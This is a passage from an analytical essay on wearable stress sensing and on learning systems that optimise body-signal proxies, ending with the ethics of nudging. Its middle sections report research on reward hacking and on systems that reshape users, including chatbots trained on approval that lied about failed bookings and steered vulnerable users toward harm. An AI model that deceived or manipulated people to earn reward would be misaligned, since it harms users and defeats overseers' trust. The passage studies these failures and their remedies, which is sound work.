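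The nurses' result is harder to interpret. An algorithm picked out possible episodes of stress, and the nurses confirmed or rejected them at the end of the shift, when they may not have remembered how they felt hours earlier. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could have failed because of poor labels rather than because the nurses' bodies gave no sign of stress.

Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by bringing everyday activities into the laboratory. They used heart recordings from 127 people who did stressful mental tasks and also stood, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed. They left out running and climbing stairs because those would have been too easy to tell apart. Their better model correctly classified 79% of the standing periods as free of mental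 stress. For walking and housework the figure was 42%, so it misclassified most of that time as stress. The same error could affect office workers, who do less housework at work but still walk to meetings.

Some of the impressive results from daily life are also unreliable. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviewed 34 studies. In 28 of them, researchers could have trained and tested their model on data from the same people, and in 13 of those they may have done so. A model can then do well by recognising a person who is usually stressed, without having learned anything about stress that applies to other people. One of these studies reported 100% accuracy using data from ten people over a single day.

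### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most of the alarms from even a good detector will be false if stress is uncommon. Suppose that a person is stressed in 10% of the time windows that the software examines. The detector catches 80% of the stressed windows, which is its sensitivity, and correctly ignores 80% of the others, which is its specificity. Out of 1,000 windows, 100 are stressed and the detector catches 80 of them. It also sounds a false alarm in 180 of the remaining 900. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

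80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

With five-minute windows, an eight-hour day would contain about 25 alarms, 17 of them false. If sensitivity stayed the same, specificity would have to reach 91% for half the alarms to be correct, and 99% for nine out of ten to be correct. Overall accuracy does not show how reliable the alarms are, because a detector that never sounded one would be right in 90% of windows.

The nurses' data show that a percentage can be misleading without the base rate. One of Kwon and colleagues' models caught 58% of the stressed periods and wrongly flagged 54% of the others. Nearly 80% of the periods in that dataset were stressed, so about 81% of the model's alarms were right, but random alarms would have been right about 80% of the time. If the nurses had been stressed only a tenth of the time, about 11% of the model's alarms would have been right.

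A designer can make the system wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. This prevents errors caused by a loose strap or a short walk, but not those caused by an hour of excitement about a new idea. How much the remaining errors matter depends on what the system does. Most people would tolerate a slightly dimmer lamp but not 17 unnecessary meditations a day.

### Personal baselines, more sensors and more context

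Defenders of these systems reply that they shouldn't be judged by a crude detector, and they do have evidence that daily stress is reflected in the body. In *Daily Stress and Heart Rate Variability Among Mindfulness Meditation Practitioners*, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) followed 90 people for three weeks using Garmin watches and questions on their phones. They analyzed heart-rate variability itself rather than the stress score. It was about 2.2 milliseconds lower when people reported more stress, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 4.0. One of the researchers works for Garmin's health division in Japan, though the reported effect is modest.

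The same study shows why such systems need personal baselines. The runners' typical variability was 47 milliseconds, against 42 for people who neither ran nor meditated. That gap is more than twice the effect of stress, so a threshold that suits one person will be wrong for another. The meditators reported less stress than the people who did neither, but their variability was no higher. Tutunji and colleagues (2023) likewise concluded that momentary stress is easiest to detect by comparison with a person's own data.

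Comparing each student with their own average does not solve the Garmin score's problem, however. Siepe and colleagues had already done this, and the link between the score and reported stress was still tiny. A system could also learn how each person's readings change with stress, including for people whose score falls as their reported stress rises. But even for a student whose link was one standard deviation stronger than average, the score would rise only 1.8 points for each extra point of reported stress.

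This kind of tailoring may help more with other signals. In *Using sensors to monitor and predict momentary feelings*, models fitted to one person predicted feelings significantly better than models fitted to a group, although they were less consistent from one person to the next. Fitting these models still requires the software to keep asking people how they feel. Participants' own beliefs about which patterns went with their feelings often matched the models' results, so it might save time to start by asking people about these patterns.

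The evidence for adding sensors is fairly weak. On the frightening speech, Kwon and colleagues' single skin-conductance count scored 0.90, while a model that combined many measures scored 0.88. Sharma and colleagues found one study that combined several types of data and reported an F1 score of 0.72. F1 penalizes both missed stress and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Personalized models scored between 0.62 and 0.66, and models that used context scored between 0.41 and 0.90. The studies differed too much in their data and methods to rank the three approaches from these figures.

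Context should in principle help software interpret a pulse, for example by letting it ignore the pulse of someone climbing the stairs, but Kwon and colleagues got mixed results when they added movement data. The models improved on people from the same study, but most of them got worse on people from a different one. Movement was strongly linked to stress in the study where the stressful task involved standing up, weakly linked among the nurses, and not linked where people mostly sat. This matters less for a room that one person uses every day, because the system can learn from that person in that setting. The most helpful context, though, is probably what she is writing and whom she has just spoken to, and an employer that collected this to interpret her pulse would learn more about her from it than from the pulse.

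### When the body and the person disagree

Another reply is that the watch may be right when it disagrees with the person's own report. People do misjudge their own stress, and some find it hard to identify their feelings. They may also answer carelessly when the phone interrupts them for the fourth time that day, and an employee who expects her manager to see the answer may not be candid.

This cannot explain much of Siepe and colleagues' result. Random error in two measures weakens the association between them, and statisticians can estimate by how much:

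true association = observed association ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. If it was one half for both the students' ratings and the watch's scores, the true association would be 0.026 ÷ 0.5, or 0.052. If it was one quarter for both, the association would be about 0.10, which is still weak. The sleep result also suggests that random error alone doesn't explain the weak association, because the students rated their sleep with a single question too, and those answers tracked the watch ten times as closely.

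A better explanation is that "stress" refers to more than one thing. Siepe and colleagues cite Guan and colleagues (2022), who found that heart rate and the Garmin stress score stayed high for some time after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch had presumably detected an immune response, and the people did feel fine, so the score and the self-reports were both correct. A room that played rain sounds in response to the score would have been trying to calm people who already felt fine.

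The standard for judging a system's readings therefore depends on what the designer claims they measure. If the claim is that the system detects how stressed people feel, people's own reports are the best evidence, and researchers can improve those reports by asking several questions close to the moment. If the claim is about strain on the body, people's feelings can't refute it, but the designer has to show that the readings predict something that matters, such as illness or poor sleep, and should not present the score as a measure of how someone feels. Fried also doubts that wearable data should be called "objective", since the readings have their own errors and gaps.

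Developers are also in a poor position to dismiss self-report, because most detectors for daily life were trained on it. They could argue that a model trained on thousands of careless answers might average out the carelessness and estimate someone's feelings better than her latest answer does. This is possible, but testing it would require a third source of evidence, such as a longer interview or the person's later behavior. It would also help to hide the score until she has answered. Van der Mee warns that many people believe a watch's stress reading and may start to worry because of it. They could then report stress caused by the reading, which would seem to confirm it.

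### Measuring attention

Attention is easier to check than stress in one respect, because people who aren't paying attention miss things. Researchers can give someone a task with occasional signals to respond to, count the lapses, and see whether a sensor predicted them. This works best for sleepiness. A driver whose eyelids stay closed for a second can't see the road, so a camera that tracks eyelids measures part of the danger directly.

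Concentration at a desk is harder to detect. Someone with a slow, steady pulse might be absorbed in a report or daydreaming. Wide pupils are no clearer, even when dim light isn't the cause. Designers treat them as a sign of mental effort, while Awada and colleagues list them as a sign of stress. In a room meant to increase focus and reduce stress, the same reading could therefore call for opposite responses.

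Existing focus measures have not resolved this. Pope and colleagues' brain index tracked how much a task involved the operator, but an operator can be fully engaged with the wrong thing. The MIT office's signs of focus were tied to people's ratings of the scenes, and those ratings did not predict how well people did on the Necker cube test.

In Züger and colleagues' study of software developers, keyboard activity was better than body signals at showing when someone could be interrupted. A fairly simple experiment, still missing, would test whether an office system's focus score predicts people's errors and missed messages better than keyboard activity does. A team could record all of these over several weeks. Without that test, an employer who sees that staff were "focused" for five hours knows only that their readings fell within a certain range.

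## What goes wrong when a system is rewarded for moving the signal?

A stress score that barely tracks how people feel does little harm on a watch, where the wearer can ignore it, but it can do much more harm in a system that learns from it. The software comes to favour whatever lowers the score, and the score can fall for reasons unrelated to how the person is doing. It can even fall because something has gone wrong that the person hasn't noticed yet.

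### The learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the designer describes the task with a state, an action and a reward. For the woman at the desk, the state might be her stress score, the time of day, the setting of the lamp and the number of messages waiting. The action is what the system does next. The reward is a number that arrives afterwards, and in the simplest design it is the improvement in the score:

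reward = stress score before the action − stress score after it

If the score is 60 when the lamp dims and 58 ten minutes later, the system receives a reward of 2 for dimming it. *Sleep Modulation* (2025) describes the same scheme for systems that act on people while they sleep, and notes that the software typically has only partial information about the sleeper's state, such as a noisy brain signal.

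Wellbeing appears nowhere in this formula. The designer is relying on it to improve whenever the score does.

It also matters which stretches of time count toward the reward. If every ten-minute stretch counts, rises in the score cancel falls, and a day's total reward is the morning score minus the evening score. If only the stretches in which the system acted count, a system that plans ahead could get more reward by letting tension build up and then soothing it. The designer also has to include doing nothing among the system's possible actions, because high scores tend to fall by themselves.

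### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the context of British monetary policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats the usual statement of his law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When nobody is trying to lower a stress score, it falls mostly for ordinary reasons, such as the person finishing a task. Once software searches for ways to lower the score, it can find unusual situations in which the score falls but the person is no better off.

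AI researchers call this reward hacking. According to the same review, the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues requires that pursuing the proxy makes the true outcome worse. Proxy gaming is slightly broader, since it includes cases where the true outcome merely fails to improve. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that the gap between the proxy and the true outcome comes from the proxy itself, whatever the optimizer's intent, and widens as the optimization gets stronger.

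A score that was a good guide to wellbeing in trials can fail once a system is rewarded for raising it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator has three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. An imperfect reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In ordinary use, these figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between reward and quality, which would look good in a sensor validation study, because the third output is too rare to lower it much. But a system that maximizes the reward will always choose the third output, which is the worst.

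### Wrong reasons for a score to fall

Often the easiest way to change a body signal is to act on the body directly, as deep breathing may have done in *DeLight*. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* explains that slowing from 15 breaths a minute to 6 makes heart rate swing more widely but should hardly change its average. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* adds that, within the normal range of breathing, the effect is the same whether people slow their breathing on their own or follow a pacer. A room that controls the sound could therefore learn to play waves at a rhythm that people's breathing tends to follow. This might do them good, since *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* cites meta-analyses in which training people to breathe this way moderately reduced stress and anxiety, but the score would improve whether or not it helped.

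Changing the temperature is a worse way to move the signal. Sweat raises skin conductance, and according to *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, people often start to sweat before they notice that they are too warm. *Analysis of Electrodermal Signal Features as Indicators of Cognitive and Emotional Reactions* warns that cooling the skin reduces the responses that researchers look for. A system that controls the thermostat and is rewarded for low skin conductance could learn to chill the room. The occupants might welcome this in summer, but in winter they could be uncomfortably cold while the system still scored well.

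Head position and small jaw movements can also change what a brain-sensing headband records. The MIT office associated lowered heads with focus, so a learning system could in principle learn to display a glaring picture at eye level, because people who lowered their heads to avoid it would be measured as more "focused".

A score can also fall because the system has removed something stressful but worthwhile. A difficult phone call, a colleague's criticism of a draft and an urgent message all raise the pulse. If the software can delay them, it will learn to do so because that lowers the score. The sensor's reading is correct, since the woman really is calmer, but she doesn't know what the software has kept from her.

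Over months, a system might change the person so that the target becomes easier to reach. Someone whose hard calls always wait until she is relaxed may stop making them, or she may get so used to the rain sounds that she can't settle without them. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* describes a related problem, in which people are calm while a device is on but no different when it is off. It cites a systematic review by Treves and colleagues (2024), which found fairly consistent effects on brain signals during neurofeedback sessions but inconsistent evidence that these effects carried over into daily life. This is evidence that the benefits don't last, but it doesn't show that people come to depend on the device.

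Finally, people can game their own readings, even without meaning to. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* describes a breathing game its author has used, in which a player can score highly while planning a shopping list. More worryingly, people can learn to suppress their emotions, which lowers skin conductance much as real calm does. Because the device gives the same pleasant feedback for every strategy that works, a user may sincerely believe that she is learning to relax. Deliberate gaming is more likely if her manager can see the score.

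Some designers of games that respond to emotion prevent this by hiding the measurement from players. *Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* (2013) says that players of such games should not be aware of the measurement, so that they can't consciously control their state. Doing the same in an office would protect the signal, but workers couldn't consent to a measurement they didn't know about.

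### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the system at the woman's desk can do one of two things when her stress score is high. The numbers below are invented, and a positive number in either column is an improvement.

| Action | Signal, ten minutes later | Wellbeing, in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights | +2 | +1 |
| Withhold an urgent message | +5 | −3 |

The software tries both actions a few times. Withholding the message earns 5 and dimming the lights earns 2, so it settles on withholding. If it does this 100 times, it earns 500 and leaves her 300 units worse off. Dimming the lights each time would have earned only 200 but left her 100 units better off. The dashboard would show the harmful policy as a success.

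Real scores are noisy, which slows the learning. If the score also varied by about 10 points for unrelated reasons, the software would need roughly 90 tries of each action before the 3-point gap reached twice its standard error. With one urgent message per working day, that would take more than four months. A vendor that pooled data from a thousand desks could detect the same gap in a morning.

Now suppose that she finds the message three hours later and her score worsens by 6. If the reward includes this cost in full, withholding earns 5 − 6 = −1, and the system learns to dim the lights. However, learning systems usually count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. With one step every ten minutes, three hours is 18 steps, so

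value of withholding = 5 − 6 × γ¹⁸

With a factor of 0.99, this is about zero and dimming scores higher. With 0.9, it is about 4.1, and the system keeps withholding messages even though its reward includes the penalty. The choice changes at a factor of about 0.96. If she finds the message at home, after taking off the wristband, the software never records the penalty.

The designer can instead write the cost into the reward by hand. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, is a real example. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, wanted it to learn when to send encouraging messages, but too many messages could annoy people until they ignored them all. Their simple algorithm looked only at the next brushing session and would have missed this, so they used

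reward = brushing quality − cost of sending a message now

Brushing quality is the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180 so that the app doesn't encourage endless brushing. The penalty applies to anyone who has recently received messages on more than about 80% of occasions, or more than about 50% if they already brush well. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same reward structure.

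Trella and colleagues still judged the algorithm by brushing quality alone, so they could check whether the added penalty served the real goal. Their approach works for harms a designer can foresee. Someone would have to think of urgent messages before adding a penalty for withholding them.

### Systems that influence the people who score them

AI safety researchers have studied a more general version of this problem. A learning system can get more reward by doing its task better, or by changing the people who provide the reward so that high reward is easier to get.

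*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system will take the second route. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so it should always defect, and an agent that cooperates must somehow be acting for future reward. Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. A simple learner that used Q-learning without population-based training also failed the test in three of five runs.

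A vendor could easily reproduce the test's conditions in an office. It might install several versions of its software and each month copy the one with the best stress scores to every customer. This would favour versions that had made occupants easier to soothe, even if each version optimized only for the next ten minutes.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. With population-based training, users' interests changed faster and further. The additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a system that learns poorly may be safer for that reason alone.

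A deeper difficulty is deciding which of a person's judgments should count once a system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the way a person evaluates things can shift along with their beliefs, preferences and emotions. In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him.

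Using Bob's original preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found flaws in all of them. The most cautious permits only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction, and in several of their examples the only such policy is to do nothing. This work is theoretical and uses toy cases, so it doesn't show how often real systems would face the problem. It does suggest that a better formula won't settle which version of a person a system should serve.

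Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to avoid that question by removing the reward for influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. In their example, an agent wants ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. A standard agent pushes him, but a path-specific objective calculates the reward as if he were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path.

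The same idea would work well for the withheld message. The designer could treat what the woman knows as delicate and calculate each reward as if the message had arrived on time. The reward for withholding it would then be roughly 0 instead of 5, and the system would dim the lights. But the designer can't treat her arousal as delicate, because the room's purpose is to change it.

In the simulated news recommender, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing a system's incentive to change people protects them only if the system won't change them much by accident, and almost anything in a room can affect how someone feels. The method also has to simulate what would have happened otherwise, because experiments alone can't show this beyond a single step.

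### What chatbots learned from approval

The closest thing to a demonstration of the withheld message comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Admitting the failure tends to earn a bad rating. After training, the chatbot lied that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

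The harm could also be selective. In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to approve of harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the conversation and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving well with everyone else. An average across all users would hide this. A room that learned to withhold messages only from its most anxious occupants would be similarly hard to detect from a company's overall figures.

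The users in that study were language models, and the researchers designed the settings so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested real people and found much milder effects. At Meta, they trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. They had good reason to trust this signal, because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot, and across ten versions of the model the predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95.

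In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. But its helpfulness and safety scores fell, even though it was also trained for both. Han and colleagues found that weighting hearts too heavily could also teach a model to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users had often given hearts at the end of pleasant conversations.

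### How much of this comes from body signals

Very little of the evidence comes from systems that learn from people's body signals. The four studies by Krueger, Carroll, Farquhar, Williams and their colleagues used no body sensors and no human participants, and Han and colleagues studied chat messages. It is well established that breathing and temperature affect people's body signals, and that people can game their own readings, at least in the sense that slow breathing reliably changes them. The claims that a learning room would withhold messages or gradually reshape its occupant are extrapolations. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* argues that such failures follow from designing devices to reward a proxy, but it presents no new data.

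Most existing studies of learning systems that act on the body are too simple or too short to find these problems. Sarikhani, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop regulation of cardiovascular system with vagus nerve stimulation*, worked entirely in simulation, so no one could feel better or worse. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* describes a study in which music adapted to listeners' heart-rate variability and skin conductance. Both signals and anxiety ratings had improved after 20 minutes, but the study had no control group, and 20 minutes is little time for a system to learn a shortcut.

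The best evidence on the other side comes from a step counter. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a trial with 7,711 people. In the first month, those with the learning assistant added about 676 steps a day, compared with 390 in the control group. In the second month, they were 490 above their starting level, compared with 289. The learning system was useful, but it had an easier task, because steps are a large part of what its designers wanted, while a slower pulse is only a sign of the state that designers want. The risk of proxy gaming probably depends more on how closely the signal matches the goal than on whether the system learns.

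### What the remedies can fix

One proposal is to keep the system short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from slowly changing people. This removes strategies that take months to work, but it doesn't prevent the withheld message, which improves the signal within ten minutes and does its harm later. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of clickbait, which attracts attention at first but eventually loses trust, so only a system with a longer view has a reason to avoid it. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to deceive even though they looked only one or two steps ahead. Krueger and colleagues' tests suggest that a vendor could also undo the short-sightedness by copying the best-scoring version of its system.

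Adding measures helps when they fail in different ways. Slow breathing increases heart-rate variability but barely changes average heart rate, so a reward that requires both to improve is harder to earn by breathing alone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops this idea by training a system against a set of plausible rewards rather than just one. But no set of body signals will reveal the withheld message, because the woman's pulse, skin and breathing would all correctly indicate that she was calmer.

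The designer needs information from outside the body, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the user. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* proposes prompting people at random moments to say whether their mind is settled, wandering or unclear, and using the answers to train the detector. The answers could also help warn the designer when the system is gaming the signal. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on models trained for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window. The correlation stays near 1 when the proxy is healthy and drifts towards 0 or below when the system is gaming it.

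This alarm would not work with the Garmin stress score, which hardly correlated with students' ratings to begin with. Asking four questions a day for a week also gives only 28 pairs of readings, so the estimated correlation would typically be off by about 0.19. A micro-randomized trial with people's answers as the outcome would be a better check.

The timing of the question matters as well. The woman will truthfully say that she feels fine if asked ten minutes after the system withholds a message, just as the simulated travellers gave good ratings for tickets they didn't have. A question that evening is more likely to reveal the harm. If the designer includes her answers in the reward, they must make up more than three sevenths of it, or about 43%, for dimming to earn the higher reward. This uses the invented numbers and assumes that her answers reflect her wellbeing perfectly. Her answers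 would then become a target too, and the system could learn to ask when she is in a good mood. The designer can avoid this by keeping some answers out of the reward and using them only as a check.

Penalizing a system for changing its users has worked in simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested such a penalty on a recommender with simulated users. Without the penalty, the system's reward was 7.49 when judged by the users' altered preferences but −0.08 by their original ones. With the penalty, the rewards were 5.28 and 6.21. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total. As part of a wider change of emphasis, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Kanwal and Tran's argument that alignment should be about regulating how AI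 influences the development of people's preferences.

All such penalties need an estimate of how the person would have been without the system. A recommender's designer can simulate this, but nobody can reliably simulate an office worker's next six months. The penalty might also discourage good changes, such as recovery from burnout. A more practical check is to switch the room's system off for randomly chosen weeks and see how the worker copes. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* would make this the main test of a meditation device, counting the device as a success only if people do better after it is gone.

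The most dependable remedy is to limit what the system can do. The version of the walking app HeartSteps described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* learns only how likely it should be to send a walking suggestion, and it sends fewer when people stop responding. The device in *Calmables* can do little except warm an ear. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* recommends that a physical dial set the strength of electrical brain or nerve stimulation, and that software be unable to change that strength in response to the readings.

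A designer can apply the same principle to the office by not letting any system scored on skin conductance control the thermostat, or any system scored on stress control messages. If the system in the example controls only the lamp, it earns 2 and does the woman 1 unit of good. Filtering messages afterward may be less reliable. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about tickets but learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder to spot.

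The limit would also stop the system from holding back trivial notifications, which is one of the more useful things it could do. A compromise would be to let it delay messages only from senders the woman has chosen, and for no more than 20 minutes. She would then know whose messages the system could delay and for how long.

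## Is changing someone's bodily state a nudge, manipulation or neither?

A lamp that can only change its light leaves little room for proxy gaming, and in the invented example it helped the woman at the desk each time, but one could still object to how it influences her. Suppose the office manager installed it only because he wants staff to feel better. The woman knows that her wristband records her pulse, but not that the lamp responds to it. She becomes anxious about her deadline, the light slowly turns warmer, and within ten minutes she has calmed down without noticing the change. Nobody has lied to her or taken away any option. The example overstates the technology's effect, since trials have found only small effects on the heart, but it lets us ask whether the influence would be wrong even if it worked perfectly.

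### A nudge needs a choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Their definition, as Yeung quotes it in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), covers "any aspect of choice architecture that alters people's behaviour in a predictable way", as long as it forbids no options and leaves economic incentives largely unchanged. Choice architecture is the way a choice is laid out. In their standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, and more people take fruit even though the cake is still available at the same price.

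On a strict reading, the lamp isn't a nudge. Like a nudge, it forbids nothing and costs the woman nothing, but it's hard to say which choice it lays out. The cafeteria manager rearranges the food without changing the customer. The lamp changes the woman herself, while her screen, her deadline and her unanswered messages look the same as before.

On a looser reading of "nudge", the lamp might be one. *Wired Emotions* (Steinert and Friedrich, 2019) suggests that brain–computer interfaces that detect or influence emotion would be well suited to nudging, because emotions shape judgments, intentions and actions. A woman might send her draft tonight if she is anxious but wait until morning if she is calm. If the manager can predict this, the lamp at least works like a nudge. But its influence is broader than that of fruit placement in a cafeteria, which affects what people choose for lunch. Lower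 arousal can affect everything she decides until it wears off, including how she answers a text from her sister.

Thaler and Sunstein also say that good nudges should make people better off, as judged by themselves. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that they mean people as judged by their "purified" preferences, roughly those they would have if they made no mistakes in reasoning. He argues that this conflicts with behavioural economists' finding that people have no stable ranking of their alternatives.

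The lamp can also change how the woman judges its effect on her. At three o'clock she may value her panic as the only thing that ever gets a report finished, but by ten past three she may be glad it has gone. Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, similarly came to approve of the conspiracy theories that had converted him. It would be sensible for the manager to ask her at some other time, perhaps the next morning, whether she wants a lamp that does this, because her pulse can't show whether she does.

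### Persuading, shaping and being able to notice

Even if the lamp isn't strictly a nudge, the main objections to nudging may apply to it. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), distinguish freedom, which they define narrowly by the alternatives open to a person, from autonomy, which depends on how far she controls her own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension gives staff a new option, but if the employer designs the scheme around known flaws in how people decide, it pushes them towards one option, and what they do partly reflects the employer's tactics. Hausman and Welch admit that ordinary persuasion may also depend heavily on a smile or an air of authority, but they still see a large difference in aim between offering someone facts and arguments and taking advantage of her inattention.

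For this reason they think hidden shaping can be worse than open constraint. They compare a seat belt law with an imaginary subliminal message, flashed during television programmes, that makes people brush their teeth. A driver who grumbles about the law still chooses to buckle up, though from restricted options, while the person brushing has not chosen in the same way. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty "as is overt coercion". By this reasoning, making everyone take a break at three o'clock might be more respectful of the woman than using the lamp, although she would probably find it more annoying.

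However, the lamp may not reduce her control. Someone who has read the same sentence four times in a panic is not deliberating well, and calming her may restore some of the control that Hausman and Welch want to protect. They approve of cooling-off periods, which counteract a flaw in people's decisions without pushing them towards any option. The lamp is similar in some ways, but it has no terms she can read, as a cooling-off period does. Calming her also isn't neutral between her options, since fear pushes her to finish tonight and relief makes it easier to go home.

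Bovens (2008) offers a more practical test in *The Ethics of Nudge*. A watchful person must, in principle, be able to spot each instance of the influence and the intention behind it, so that she can protest if the people in charge go too far. Bovens doesn't ask for a sign beside every bowl of fruit, which would defeat the purpose. He observes that nudges tend to work best "in the dark", because students who learn why the fruit is at the front may reach for the cake. The test is also meant to explain why nudges seem more acceptable than subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters spliced into a television programme. Even if a government announced that it used both methods, people couldn't detect any particular picture without special equipment, whereas anyone who looks can see where the fruit is.

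A line in the staff handbook would tell the woman what type of influence the office uses, but it wouldn't let her spot each instance. She might notice that the light is warmer than it was at lunch, but she couldn't tell whether the lamp was responding to her pulse or following the clock. So the lamp fails the test, although a small indicator that glows whenever the lamp responds to her would easily fix this. The indicator might not spoil the effect, since light can act on the body of someone who knows about it. But participants in the *DeLight* study reported the most stress under an orange light that they had been told signalled stress.

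Some philosophers care less about whether people can detect a nudge than about whether they can easily resist it. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can easily resist a nudge they haven't noticed. A diner who dislikes fruit will reach past it even if she has never thought about the layout. This defence works less well for the lamp, because the woman can't decide to keep her pulse up the way the diner can decide to take cake. She can resist only by switching the lamp off or moving away, and she has no reason to do either unless she knows what it does.

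Bovens also distinguishes nudges by whose aims they serve. He worries less when a nudge helps people do what they already want overall, as with dieters who give in to cream puffs. He worries more about a person who believes, perhaps rightly, that she is an exception to the statistics, such as the woman who thinks she writes better under pressure. He raises the possibility that people whose surroundings keep correcting them will lose the ability to govern themselves, though he treats this as an empirical question that a study of short-term success can't answer.

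### Every room has some lighting

Defenders of nudging reply that influence is unavoidable. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) restates Thaler and Sunstein's argument that anyone who designs the setting in which people decide will affect what they decide, so designers might as well use this power for good. For a room, this is clearly correct up to a point, because somebody has to choose the bulb and every bulb has some effect on the people under it. Hausman and Welch accept that if shaping people's choices is unavoidable, it must be permissible.

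An office needs light, but it doesn't need a lamp that follows someone's pulse. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) also argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that policy-makers who intentionally intervene in people's lives take on responsibilities, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that something would have influenced people anyway. This is a good reply to a manager who disclaims responsibility, but it doesn't distinguish the lamp from an ordinary bulb, because casino owners also choose their fixed lighting intentionally. If the lamp is worse, the reason must have something to do with how it responds to people.

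Responding to a person's weak moments isn't wrong in itself, since a friend does the same when he sees that the woman is tense and lowers his voice. The lamp also acts on one person for a few minutes when she is anxious, while a permanently dim room acts on everyone all day, including people it makes drowsy. If the worry were the amount of influence, the lamp might well be the better choice.

Yeung identifies a more important difference by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump treats every vehicle alike, ambulances included, and a driver who doesn't mind the jolt can ignore it. If a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the software gives her a new one from where she is now. Yeung calls this kind of influence a hypernudge. It continually adjusts to the person's behaviour, to changes around her and to patterns across the population, and it sends data to whoever designed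 it. One change in the software can also affect millions of people.

She writes about software that guides people's decisions by making some information more prominent, and she distinguishes it from systems that make the decisions themselves. The lamp has the feedback loop of a hypernudge, but it belongs with the second kind because it dims without first making a suggestion the woman could ignore.

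This matters most when she disagrees with the target. She might be working herself up on purpose, because she is about to tell the manager the deadline is unreasonable and knows she backs down when calm. A fixed lamp, however soothing, wouldn't react to her efforts. A negative feedback loop treats her rising pulse as an error and counteracts it, and nothing in the signal distinguishes a state she chose from one she fell into.

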